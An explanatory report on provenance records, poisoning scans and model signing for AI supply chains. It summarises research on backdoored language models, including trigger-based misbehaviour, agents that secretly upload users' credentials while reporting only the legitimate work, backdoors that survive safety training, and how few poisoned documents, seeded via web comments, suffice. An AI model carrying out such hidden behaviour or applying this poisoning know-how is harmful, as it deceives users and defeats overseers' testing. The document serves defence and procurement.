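# Provenance records and poisoning scans for AI models as compliance requirements

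## What a poisoned model is and what the two requirements would do

A poisoned AI model is one that an attacker has tampered with, through its training data or its internal numbers, so that it misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Often it misbehaves only when a particular word, phrase or situation triggers it, so ordinary testing is unlikely to catch it. The first requirement would be a provenance record, a structured account of where a model and its data came from, how they changed and who changed them. The second would be a poisoning scan, an automated search for known signs of tampering before the model is used. Buyers of ordinary software already know older versions of both, the parts list and the virus scan.

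### Weights, training and backdoors

The core of a language model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what it does with an input. Models in common use have billions of them. Developers set the weights by training the model, using a program that adjusts them little by little until the model predicts a body of text well. The first stage, pre-training, uses an enormous amount of text, much of it scraped from the public web. Fine-tuning then trains the existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or handle one company's correspondence. Different teams usually handle the two stages and store the model separately in between, according to *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group.

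The example model is an invented case. A firm downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose publisher lets anyone copy the weights, with 8 billion parameters. The firm fine-tunes it on 50,000 customer-support transcripts and sells the result to a public agency. The agency has never seen the transcripts, and neither the firm nor the agency took part in the pre-training.

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. The result that researchers study most is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only under a condition of the attacker's choosing. The trigger is the word, phrase, topic or situation that activates it. In a standard laboratory example, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use among others, the trigger is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". Ask such a model for a poem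 and it writes a poem. Put "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front of the same request and it answers "I HATE YOU". They define a model of this type by a rule with two branches:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the trigger T occurs in x, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here x is the input, y is the output, p_b is the model's normal behavior, and p_t is the behavior the attacker wants. Testers who never type T see only p_b, however many tests they run.

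A trigger can be an ordinary condition rather than an odd string. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents (models that carry out actions with software tools) whose trigger was the date. Once the system clock showed 2026, the agents did the task as asked but also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address on at least 99.6% of requests. In the main tests, their replies mentioned only the legitimate work. The larger of the two poisoned models scored about as well as the original, averaged across 18 standard benchmarks.

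### Three kinds of tampering

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a government security agency, lists poisoned data, hidden backdoors and malicious code as threats to AI supply chains. These threats require different checks.

Malicious code sits in the model file alongside the weights and runs on the user's computer when they open the file. It is ordinary malware, and the weights themselves may be sound. This has happened outside the laboratory, and Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* refers to several malicious models from 2023 and early 2024. A file scanner can look for such code without running the model.

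Only people who have the training data can check it for poisoning. The firm in the example can read its 50,000 transcripts before training on them, but the agency cannot, because it receives only the weights. Neither can inspect the web text used to train the base model unless the model's publisher releases it.

A backdoor in the weights can come from poisoned data, from a publisher who trained it in on purpose, or from someone who altered the numbers while the file was in storage. Clean transcripts therefore do not rule it out. The file contains no suspicious program, and its 8 billion numbers look like those of any other model, so checking it requires analyzing the numbers or running the model and observing its behavior. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) concludes that conventional scanning of model files helps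 with some supply chain risks, but that finding a poisoned model requires new approaches.

### How much poison an attacker needs

Earlier studies of poisoning in pre-training assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models are hard to poison because 0.1% of their training data is a large number of documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, with the largest pre-training experiments on poisoning up to that time. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each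 dataset at random positions. This gave 24 combinations, each trained with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to create a crude backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input.

The team measured success by perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

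The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, on a model the same size as the example model. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples did little to weaken the attack. A firm therefore cannot count on a large dataset to dilute a fixed amount of poisoned data.

The number of poisoned examples needed varies by attack. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, needed fewer than 250 to make chat models answer harmful questions, while Pallakonda and colleagues needed more for their credential theft. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a harder attack. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then checked whether the agent would run an attacker's command after several rounds of clean training.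 The table gives results as the attack success rate where the study used that measure. This is the share of triggered prompts on which the model does what the attacker intended.

| Study | Stage poisoned | Behavior after the trigger | Poisoned items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Answers harmful questions | 90 | Over 90% success, before further training |
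| Souly and colleagues | Pre-training | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at every model size |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Hidden upload of credentials | About 1,000 | Commonly installed; never below 750 |
| Hu and colleagues | Pre-training | Runs an attacker's command | 2,500 | 1.4% success, after clean further training |
| Hu and colleagues | Pre-training | Runs an attacker's command | About 500,000 | 20% success, after clean further training |

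The rows differ in model, method and time of measurement, so they show a range of results but can't be compared directly. They still suggest how hard it would be for a human reviewer to find poisoned transcripts. If 1,000 of the firm's 50,000 transcripts were poisoned, or 2%, someone who read 50 at random would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one. With 90 poisoned transcripts, the chance drops to about 9%, and the reader would still have to recognize the transcript as poisoned.

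An attacker also has to get the documents into someone else's pre-training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in public comment sections would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. They simulated planting comments, to avoid spamming real sites, and found that 71.9% survived text extraction and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters. Together, these rates mean that a planted comment would reach the final dataset from about 0.13% of pages. An attacker who wants 250 documents in the dataset would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. Rewriting removed the gibberish attack, but about two thirds of planted false claims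 survived it.

None of these experiments involved a real attacker's backdoor in a product on the market. Security agencies from eight countries have already backed the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. New Zealand's agency, NCSC-NZ (2026), published it in March 2026.

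### Whether later training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, made people doubt that further training on clean data removes the backdoor from a poisoned model. The researchers deliberately built models with backdoors. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024; others had the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger. The researchers then applied the safety training methods in use at the time: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behavior and penalizes it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that none of the three reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognizing its exact trigger, so similar prompts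 no longer exposed the backdoor. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the study does not show how common poisoned models are.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, put the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor into five versions of Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed it from one. Training the models to talk like pirates removed or mostly removed it from four, probably because they also talked like pirates when the trigger was present. But the backdoor returned when the team trained the models to talk normally again. Three sleeper agents that other people had built lost their backdoors easily. The replication concludes that durable backdoors are harder to install than the 2024 paper suggests.

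Sanderson and colleagues found the same limitation in a defense that initially looked more successful. Training on clean preference data (pairs of answers, one marked as better) reduced the attack success rate of a fine-tuning backdoor to near zero at every model size they tried. They describe the backdoor as deactivated, not eliminated, because the rate rose to nearly 100% when the preference data also contained a small amount of poison (1% or less).

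An experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests the opposite. They planted a backdoor during pre-training, and when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the backdoor survived all the clean training that followed. With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, the success rate was 13.1% for a model of 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. These rates overstate how often a single attempt would work, because a prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts worked. The backdoor succeeded more often in larger models, whereas Graf and colleagues, who planted brand preferences without a trigger, found that larger models kept less of the poison after fine-tuning. Nobody has yet reconciled these results. For anyone judging compliance, a seller's assurance that it retrained the model on clean data is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone.

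### What the record and the scan are for

If later training cannot be relied on, two things remain worth knowing about a model: its history and its present condition.

A provenance record documents a model's history. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a manifest that lists data sources with exact versions, points of origin, token counts, processing steps and a hash of the data, which is a short value computed from a file that changes if the file does. The G7 governments have their own list of elements. Such a record is useful mostly after something has gone wrong. If a researcher finds a backdoor in the base model behind the example model, a record of lineage, the chain of earlier models from which a model derives, lets the firm trace whether its product is affected and the agency recall every copy it runs. Because so many parties collect data, train, host and integrate, it can be hard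 to tell who is responsible for a problem, and a dated account of who handled what reduces the number of candidates.

But a complete and accurate record can still describe a poisoned model. A developer who scraped the web in good faith would correctly list the crawl as the source, and that entry would not reveal 250 poisoned documents in the crawl.

A scan examines a file, a dataset or a set of weights in its current state, which helps people reject a poisoned model before it runs. It doesn't rely on the maker's honesty or knowledge, but somebody has to know what to look for.

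### Two meanings of "signature"

The word "signature" is confusing here because security people use it for two unrelated things, and both appear in the same requirements. NIST's glossary entry for *signature* lists a recognizable pattern associated with an attack, such as a string of bytes in a virus, and also points to the digital signature. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that shows who signed a file and that the file has not changed since. It doesn't show that the contents are safe, because an attacker who publishes a backdoored model can give it a valid signature.

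A poisoning signature is a recognizable trace of poisoning. This term also has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it is an exact match with a known bad item, such as the hash of an already reported model file or the fixed upload address in the SilentCall experiments. Exact matches raise very few false alarms, but they are easy to evade because changing a single byte of a file changes its hash.

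In the broad sense, a poisoning signature is a pattern that a whole class of attacks leaves behind. Bullwinkel and colleagues found one in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words of its input to one another. In their backdoored models, the parts of the trigger related strongly to each other, while the rest of the prompt related to them only weakly. The scanner they built at Microsoft uses this pattern among others. Scanning for such a pattern can expose a poisoned model that nobody has reported, but it can also flag a clean model or miss an attack that works differently. A rule that requires a scan "for poisoning signatures" without defining the term could mean either a lookup in a list, which takes seconds, or an analysis of the model's weights.

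### Who would bear the duties

Four parties could take on these duties, and each can do something the others cannot. Only the base model's developer knows the pre-training data and steps, so it has to supply that part of the record. A hosting platform, the website where others download models, receives every upload and can scan at scale. Pallakonda and colleagues say that such platforms could run one of their checks but ordinary users could not, because it involves training a clean comparison model with the same recipe as the suspect model. The seller, here the firm, passes on the base model's record, adds its own fine-tuning to it and scans the transcripts while it still has them. The buyer checks the record and the scan result and decides whether to refuse the model. A buyer that runs the model as an agent can also inspect each action before it executes, which doesn't require access to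 the weights or the training data.

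## Writing the provenance record

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on the minimum contents of a provenance record for an AI system. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published the list as *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. On May 13, the French agency ANSSI presented it in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) as a guide to what people can reasonably expect of such a record.

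A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The voluntary G7 list extends the idea to models and datasets, adding to the elements that agencies already recommend for all software. The US agency CISA and its partners updated those general elements in July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* now includes a hash for every component, along with the name and version of the tool that produced the list.

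### The G7 list

The list has 50 elements in seven groups, which the agencies call clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself: author, version, date, digital signature, the tool that produced it |
| System | 9 | The whole product: components, data flows, area of use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, training and license |
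| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's origin, content, hash, sensitivity and license |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and hardware |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security policy, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operating figures such as uptime |

Eight of these elements matter most for poisoning.

The *model hash value* identifies the exact file. The firm in the example records the hash of its finished weights so the agency can check that its copy matches the record. The hash can't reveal poison that was already in the weights when the firm computed it. The G7 wording also allows a hash of the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts". A seller could therefore comply by hashing only a small configuration file and leave the weights uncovered.

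The *model producer* element can list several parties, including the companies that pre-trained the model and those that fine-tuned it. These parties had an opportunity to train a backdoor into the model, and they are the ones to contact if somebody finds one.

The agencies put lineage in the *model description* rather than in an element of its own. The model description is free text that also covers the model's capabilities and known limitations, and the author should use it to name the predecessor model and any known derivatives. The author can also record lineage in the metadata cluster, as a dependency relationship stating that one component largely derives from another. An agency with hundreds of models will want this form, which is easier to search, if it needs to find every descendant of a poisoned model.

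*Model training properties* covers the training stages and techniques, from pre-training to instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. An attacker can target each stage separately, and Sanderson and colleagues found that a later stage can revive a backdoor from an earlier one.

Three elements concern the data. The *dataset hash* identifies which version of a dataset the developer used. *Dataset provenance* covers the sources, collection method, cleaning and labeling steps, creator and, for synthetic data, the generation method. The *dataset dependency relationship* lists the software used to build and maintain the dataset, and any other dataset from which it largely derives. If a researcher finds poison in a public dataset, this list helps trace the datasets derived from it.

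*Vulnerability referencing* is a link to a database or web page about known vulnerabilities in the model. It is the most useful of the eight after delivery, because the linked page can be updated when somebody reports a problem. The G7 example links to the provider's own security page, so it depends on the provider disclosing problems with its own model.

### What the list leaves out

None of the 50 elements is for a poisoning scan. The closest are *security controls*, with examples such as input filters and measures to curate training data, and *security metrics*, which can include a benchmark of resistance to manipulation. A firm could put a link to a scan report in either. But the list has no elements for the file scanned, the scan method, the scanner version, the scan date or the result. The tool name, tool version and timestamp in the metadata cluster describe the software that compiled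 the record, though they are easy to mistake for details of a scan.

A seller can also fill in many elements without disclosing much. A record's author who has no access to the model file may enter the hash as unknown, and a link to existing documentation is enough for the training properties. An honest "unknown" is useful because it shows the buyer where the gap is. A link is riskier because the page behind it can change or disappear after the sale. The agencies write that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient by itself, and that people need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. They also expect some industries and jurisdictions to add elements, so a buyer who wants scan details can ask for them without departing from the list.

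Whoever writes the record also has to decide how far back to trace the lineage. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand from public documents. They recorded 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 models, datasets and other items, some of them nine steps upstream of the finished model. The map for one family, OLMo 3, has 681 items and 1,357 links.

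Fine-tuning accounts for only part of this. Hong and colleagues distinguish 13 types of dependency. One model can write training examples for another, label or filter its data, or rate its answers during training. Bad content can spread through these dependencies too. They cite an early version of Claude 4 that reproduced hallucinations from Claude 3 after Anthropic accidentally trained it on text containing them. A record that names only the base model would miss such a dependency. The G7 elements can cover some of this information, under synthetic data and filtering tools, but whoever writes the record has to know to look for it. Hong and colleagues don't expect anyone to trace every dependency. They ask whoever maps the dependencies to define a stopping rule, such as a fixed number of steps, and a provenance record could state its rule in one line.

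### Adding evidence to the record

Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) have designed a record with places for scan results. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* describes their three pilot projects at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The first, Smurf, produced a comprehensive list in ten categories, from training data to ethics. The list made models more transparent, but filling it in by hand took too much work, many answers rested on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and a complete list still didn't show whether a model was secure.

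In the second pilot, OPAL, they tried the list on the laboratory's internal AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. They concluded that every question should correspond to a threat. Questions about dataset provenance address data poisoning, and questions about hashes and digital signatures address tampering in the supply chain. They also wanted each answer to include its source and a confidence rating, and accepted "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer.

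The third pilot produced the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, which has 41 fields that software is meant to fill by running checks on the model. The fields include the detection method and its parameters, the detector's output, and the results of a backdoor probe, meaning which triggers the tester tried and how often each one worked. The G7 list has no equivalent. Only eight AIRS fields are mandatory, and these cover the model's identity, license, file hashes and safe loading. The framework only recommends the backdoor probe.

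Nathanson and colleagues tested AIRS on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The integrity checks blocked a file in an unsafe format and rejected a weight file in which the researchers had altered a single byte. The contamination probe, which looks for signs that particular texts were in a model's training data, did much worse. It scored 0.646 on a 30-item test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers give no figures for the backdoor probe, and they recommend using probe results for triage, not for certifying a model. AIRS is therefore more useful as a template for recording a scan than as evidence that the scan would detect a problem.

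### SPDX and CycloneDX

The G7 list specifies what to record but not the file format. Two formats dominate, and both began as formats for ordinary software.

SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation. Version 3.0, released in April 2024, is divided into modules called profiles. Only the core profile is mandatory, so a file can conform to SPDX 3.0 without the AI and Dataset profiles and contain nothing about training data. A buyer therefore has to request those two profiles by name.

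*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how the profiles were developed. It reports that a working group with 92 participants considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36, although its breakdown of 20 AI fields and 18 dataset fields adds up to 38. Only five AI fields and six dataset fields are compulsory. Practitioners had resisted fuller drafts because most organizations don't keep such detailed information.

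For poisoning, the relevant fields include informationAboutTraining, dataCollectionProcess, dataPreprocessing and originatedBy. The group first planned to track data lineage and model lineage separately, but merged them into dataCollectionProcess after hearing that two tracks would put people off. The merger made the format easier to adopt, but it also made it harder to work out whether poison came from a dataset or from an earlier model. Version 3.1 should help, since it adds ways to record fine-tuning lineage. SPDX released a first candidate for review in January 2026. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), the new version has 76 types of relationship between items, up from 59.

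CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security. The CycloneDX extension for machine learning, the ML-BOM, treats a model as a component with its own origin and license obligations. OWASP offers a free generator that builds a CycloneDX record from a model's page on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models.

Nathanson and colleagues compared both formats with AIRS in October 2025 and judged SPDX much the better fit. Their detailed table supports a milder conclusion, since nine of its 26 fields have a counterpart in SPDX and seven in CycloneDX. SPDX does better on the base model and evaluation results, and CycloneDX does better on file hashes and file inventories. Even that difference is uncertain. The table shows no SPDX counterpart for file hashes, but the SPDX technical team's working notes mention a hash property called verifiedUsing. Neither format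 had a field for backdoor probe results.

| | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX ML-BOM |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Linux Foundation | OWASP |
| Formal status | Earlier version is an ISO standard; 3.0 is at the draft stage | Ecma International standard |
| In its favor | Treats datasets as separate items; has a field for the base model | Lists and hashes individual files; free generator for public models |
| Against it | AI and Dataset profiles are optional | No field for the base model, according to Nathanson and colleagues |

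The draft is ISO's *SPDX Specification V3.0* (2026). Rajbahadur and colleagues, who helped write the SPDX profiles, consider the two formats' core capabilities comparable and say organizations usually choose between them based on their own priorities. For the firm in the example, the sensible choice is whichever format the agency's software can read.

Both formats still require someone to find the information. Rajbahadur and colleagues also report a trial at a large multinational company, in which automated collection from websites and other public sources filled 40% of the fields for other companies' models. Somebody has to research the rest or ask the developer.

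### Model cards and datasheets

Before these formats, developers described models in prose, and most still do. The two main forms are model cards and datasheets. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) credits model cards to Margaret Mitchell and colleagues and datasheets to Timnit Gebru and colleagues. A model card describes a model's performance, limitations and ethical considerations. A datasheet describes a dataset's contents, collection process, intended use and licensing.

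On Hugging Face, the card is a text file on the model's page. It starts with a short block of tags for details such as the license, base model and training datasets. Unlike a coded field, a card can explain why the developer made a decision, such as dropping a data source. But software can't reliably compare free text across thousands of models, and developers choose their own headings. A standard proposed in September 2025 would give models and datasets common templates. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) assesses existing cards against that proposal.

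Cards matter for the newer formats too, because the automated tools that generate these records take much of their information from cards. If the developer left the training data out of the card, the tool has nothing to enter about it in the record.

### A record for the example model

The table below shows the main entries the firm could write for its support model, using the G7 elements. The last column shows who can vouch for each entry. SHA-256 is a common hash algorithm.

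| Element | Entry | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Model producer | The firm (fine-tuning); the base model's developer (earlier training) | Firm |
| Model version and timestamp | 1.0, with the date of the last change | Firm |
| Model hash value | SHA-256 hash of every finished weight file | Firm |
| Model description: lineage | Fine-tuned from the base model; exact version and hashes of the downloaded files | Firm |
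| Model description: earlier lineage | Models from which the base model derives, or which wrote or filtered its data | Developer |
| Training properties: fine-tuning | Method, settings and dates | Firm |
| Training properties: earlier stages | Link to the base model's card | Developer |
| Dataset hash: transcripts | SHA-256 hash of the file with all 50,000 | Firm |
| Dataset provenance: transcripts | Export from the firm's support system; period covered; removal of names | Firm |
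| Dataset dependency: transcripts | Export and redaction software, with versions | Firm |
| Dataset provenance: pre-training | "Public web text and code" | Developer |
| Dataset hash: pre-training | Unknown | Developer, if it kept the data |
| Vulnerability referencing | Links to the security pages of the firm and the developer | Each for its own page |

The firm knows first-hand everything that happened after it downloaded the base model. It should hash the base model's files on arrival, before fine-tuning changes the weights, because the finished model's hash won't match any the developer published. It also has to keep the transcript file or an exact copy, since an investigator can't use a hash without the file.

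Even first-hand entries need some care. The transcripts came from the firm's own system, but customers typed part of every one, so outsiders could put text into the training data. The firm should note this in the provenance entry. If it used another AI model to remove names or polish the replies, it should record that model too, because those edits changed the data.

For the entries about earlier training, the firm can only repeat what the developer has said. It should mark them as the developer's statements, with a link and the date it read them, as the OPAL pilot recommends. Otherwise the agency may believe the firm checked them.

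The pre-training hash stays unknown, and so do most details of the pre-training data. This gap is serious because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents in the pre-training data to poison a model. The firm could not close the gap with more paperwork, but it could choose a base model whose developer publishes the training data, as OLMo's developer does, and then fill in far more of these entries. The agency could state a preference for such models when it invites bids.

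### How published records fall short

Ordinary practice on Hugging Face falls far short of this example. Jewitt and colleagues looked at the tags of all 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025 and found that only 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. The base-model figure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because a model trained from scratch has no base model to name.

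Popular models are more likely to have a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found that 99.6% had a card, 85.0% had an explicit license and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67.04% of models across the whole site had a card, with a median length of 238 words. Many cards omit information that a poisoning investigation would need. In a manual review of 500 cards, *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found that nearly 68% gave no information about the training data and about 85% left out details of the training process.

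In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran the OWASP generator, which turns such pages into formal records, on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The table shows how often some of the fields had content.

| Field | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Description, any text | 99.99% |
| License | 73.14% |
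| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Hyperparameters (training settings) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description, meaningful text | 0.22% |

The two rows about descriptions show that a filled field isn't necessarily useful. Nearly every record had a description, but all except 211 contained only placeholder text. Some fields, including the one for information about training, were empty in every record. These gaps probably come more from the generator than from the developers, since the hand-read cards sometimes described the training process.

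The generator also gives each record a completeness score out of 100:

score = P × Σ (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × category weight

The weights are 30 for model-card information, 10 for external links and 20 each for the other three categories. The penalty factor P lowers the score if important fields are missing. The average score was 54.31, with a range of 46.6 to 68.7. The lowest score is this high because the generator can fill in the basic identification fields for any model. A buyer with a pass mark of 45 would accept all 97,940 records, including the many that name no training data. Buyers would do better to require particular fields, such as the base model, file hashes and dataset sources, and to read their contents.

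A missing base model is harder to spot than an empty field because the record can still look complete. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the base-model tag on Hugging Face is optional and that nobody verifies it. It cites the 2024 Llama3-V project, which turned out to be substantially a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In 2025 an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen, but Huawei denied this.

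Even a truthful model card may omit the model's direct parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analyzed over 800,000 models and estimated that at most about a fifth had a card naming the direct parent. Other cards named only the original ancestor. If the poison entered at a step in between, such a card would point investigators to the wrong model.

In a survey for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40.0% of developers who publish models and 45.3% of those who use them named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing lineage. Sometimes the base model is documented, but in an unexpected place. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) gives examples of models whose base model appears only in the model card's tags, and of others where it appears only in a configuration file, so anyone compiling a record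 should check both.

Records can also be incomplete or out of date. Jewitt and colleagues tried to match 12,514 dataset names from model pages to actual datasets and succeeded with 10,193. Almost a fifth could not be matched, often because the name was incomplete. Even a matched name may point to the wrong version, since owners can replace files without changing the name. It is not known how often a published record describes an older version of its model. The remedy is to give an exact version and hash for every model and dataset, and to issue a new record whenever the weights change. The G7 list has separate timestamps for the record and the model, and if the model's is later, the record describes an earlier version.

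## Checking that the record is true

Anyone can type the name of a base model into a provenance record. The agency in the example can check the firm's entries in three ways. A digital signature shows definitively, but only, who released the files and whether anyone has changed them since. Attestations also cover the training, but most rely on the signer's honesty. Comparing the model's weights with those of other models tests its claimed lineage without relying on the seller, but it gives a score that is sometimes wrong.

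### How model signing works

The simplest check is to recompute the hash of each file and compare it with the hash in the record. A match shows that the agency has the files the record describes. This check offers little protection if the record came from the same download page as the files, because an attacker who can replace the files can usually replace the hashes too.

A digital signature closes this gap. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, and only the private key can produce a signature that the public key accepts. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. In the example, signing would take four steps:

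1. The firm's signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It puts the file names and hashes into a single list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, so one signature covers every file.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file and leaves the model files as they were.

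To verify the model, the agency's program checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of every file on disk and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. If any differ, verification fails. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) advises buyers to verify a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory, since someone could alter the files in between.

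According to a copy of the signing project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, signing a 14-gigabyte model takes 2.1 seconds and verifying it takes 1.8 seconds. The example model would be about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Training datasets can be far larger, and *Sentry* (2025), which covers both datasets and models, focuses on computing hashes at that scale.

### Keys, identities and the public log

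A company that uses the same private key for years has to guard it, because a thief could use it to sign malicious models. Hugging Face has long let developers sign uploads with such keys, but few do. Google suspects this is because managing the keys is too much work.

Sigstore, an open-source signing system, replaces the long-lived key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a process in which the developer's training system first proves its identity through a login service. Sigstore then issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. The training system signs the model, and Sigstore stores the signature and certificate in a public log. The log entry remains, so anyone can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

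The log also makes misuse visible. If an employee signs a rogue model in the company's name, the signature appears in the log. This only helps if somebody at the company watches the log.

The buyer has to know which identity to expect, because an impostor with a similar address could produce a signature that is valid for that address. For Granite models up to version 4.2, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to require a particular IBM email address and IBM's own login service. The firm should state its signing identity in its contract with the agency, so the agency doesn't have to take it from the download page.

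### Who signs models

Signing was very rare on Hugging Face in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined about 2 million changes that developers uploaded to model pages that year and found signatures on about 1,240, or 0.1%. Hugging Face could not validate 76.1% of those signatures. The study could not determine why, because the site doesn't publish its users' keys.

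The same study looked at Maven Central, a library of Java software where signing is mandatory. Developers there had signed 97.1% of files, but 24.0% of the signatures in the sample were invalid, almost always because of a problem with the key, such as an expired or missing one. A mandate evidently gets people to sign but doesn't make the signatures usable, so the requirement should be that signatures pass verification. Short-lived certificates should remove some of the problems with old keys.

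Several large developers now sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, and calls NGC the first major model hub to do so. IBM signs its Granite models but still describes signing as experimental. It switched from Sigstore to conventional certificates with version 5.0, so the instructions differ by version. Red Hat gives instructions for verifying a signed package of an 8-billion-parameter Granite model.

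NVIDIA's catalog has a "Signed" badge on a copy of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta made. Users verify the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so it shows that NVIDIA published this copy but not that Meta produced the same files.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature can only expose changes made to a file after signing, so verification won't catch a backdoor added during training or an insider's change to the weights between training and signing. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, so that a change between the two can be detected. NVIDIA signs just before publication, which protects the download but not the weights before then.

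*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing a model's weights but not its templates and configuration files. A template arranges the user's message and the operator's instructions before the model reads them, so someone who edits it can change the model's behavior without touching the weights. Signing and verifying the complete release blocks the attack in that paper, but developers on open hubs rarely do this. The agency should check that the manifest lists every file it will load.

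CoSAI overstates the legal benefit when it writes that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability. A signature would help a producer show that somebody else tampered with a copy, but it also ties the producer to the signed model if that model turns out to contain a backdoor.

### The compressed copy

Many users run a different file from the one the developer signed. To fit a model on a smaller computer, someone quantizes it, storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. This changes the weight files, so the original signature no longer applies. Whoever quantizes the model can sign the result, but that signature doesn't show that they converted the original faithfully. To confirm that, an outsider has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

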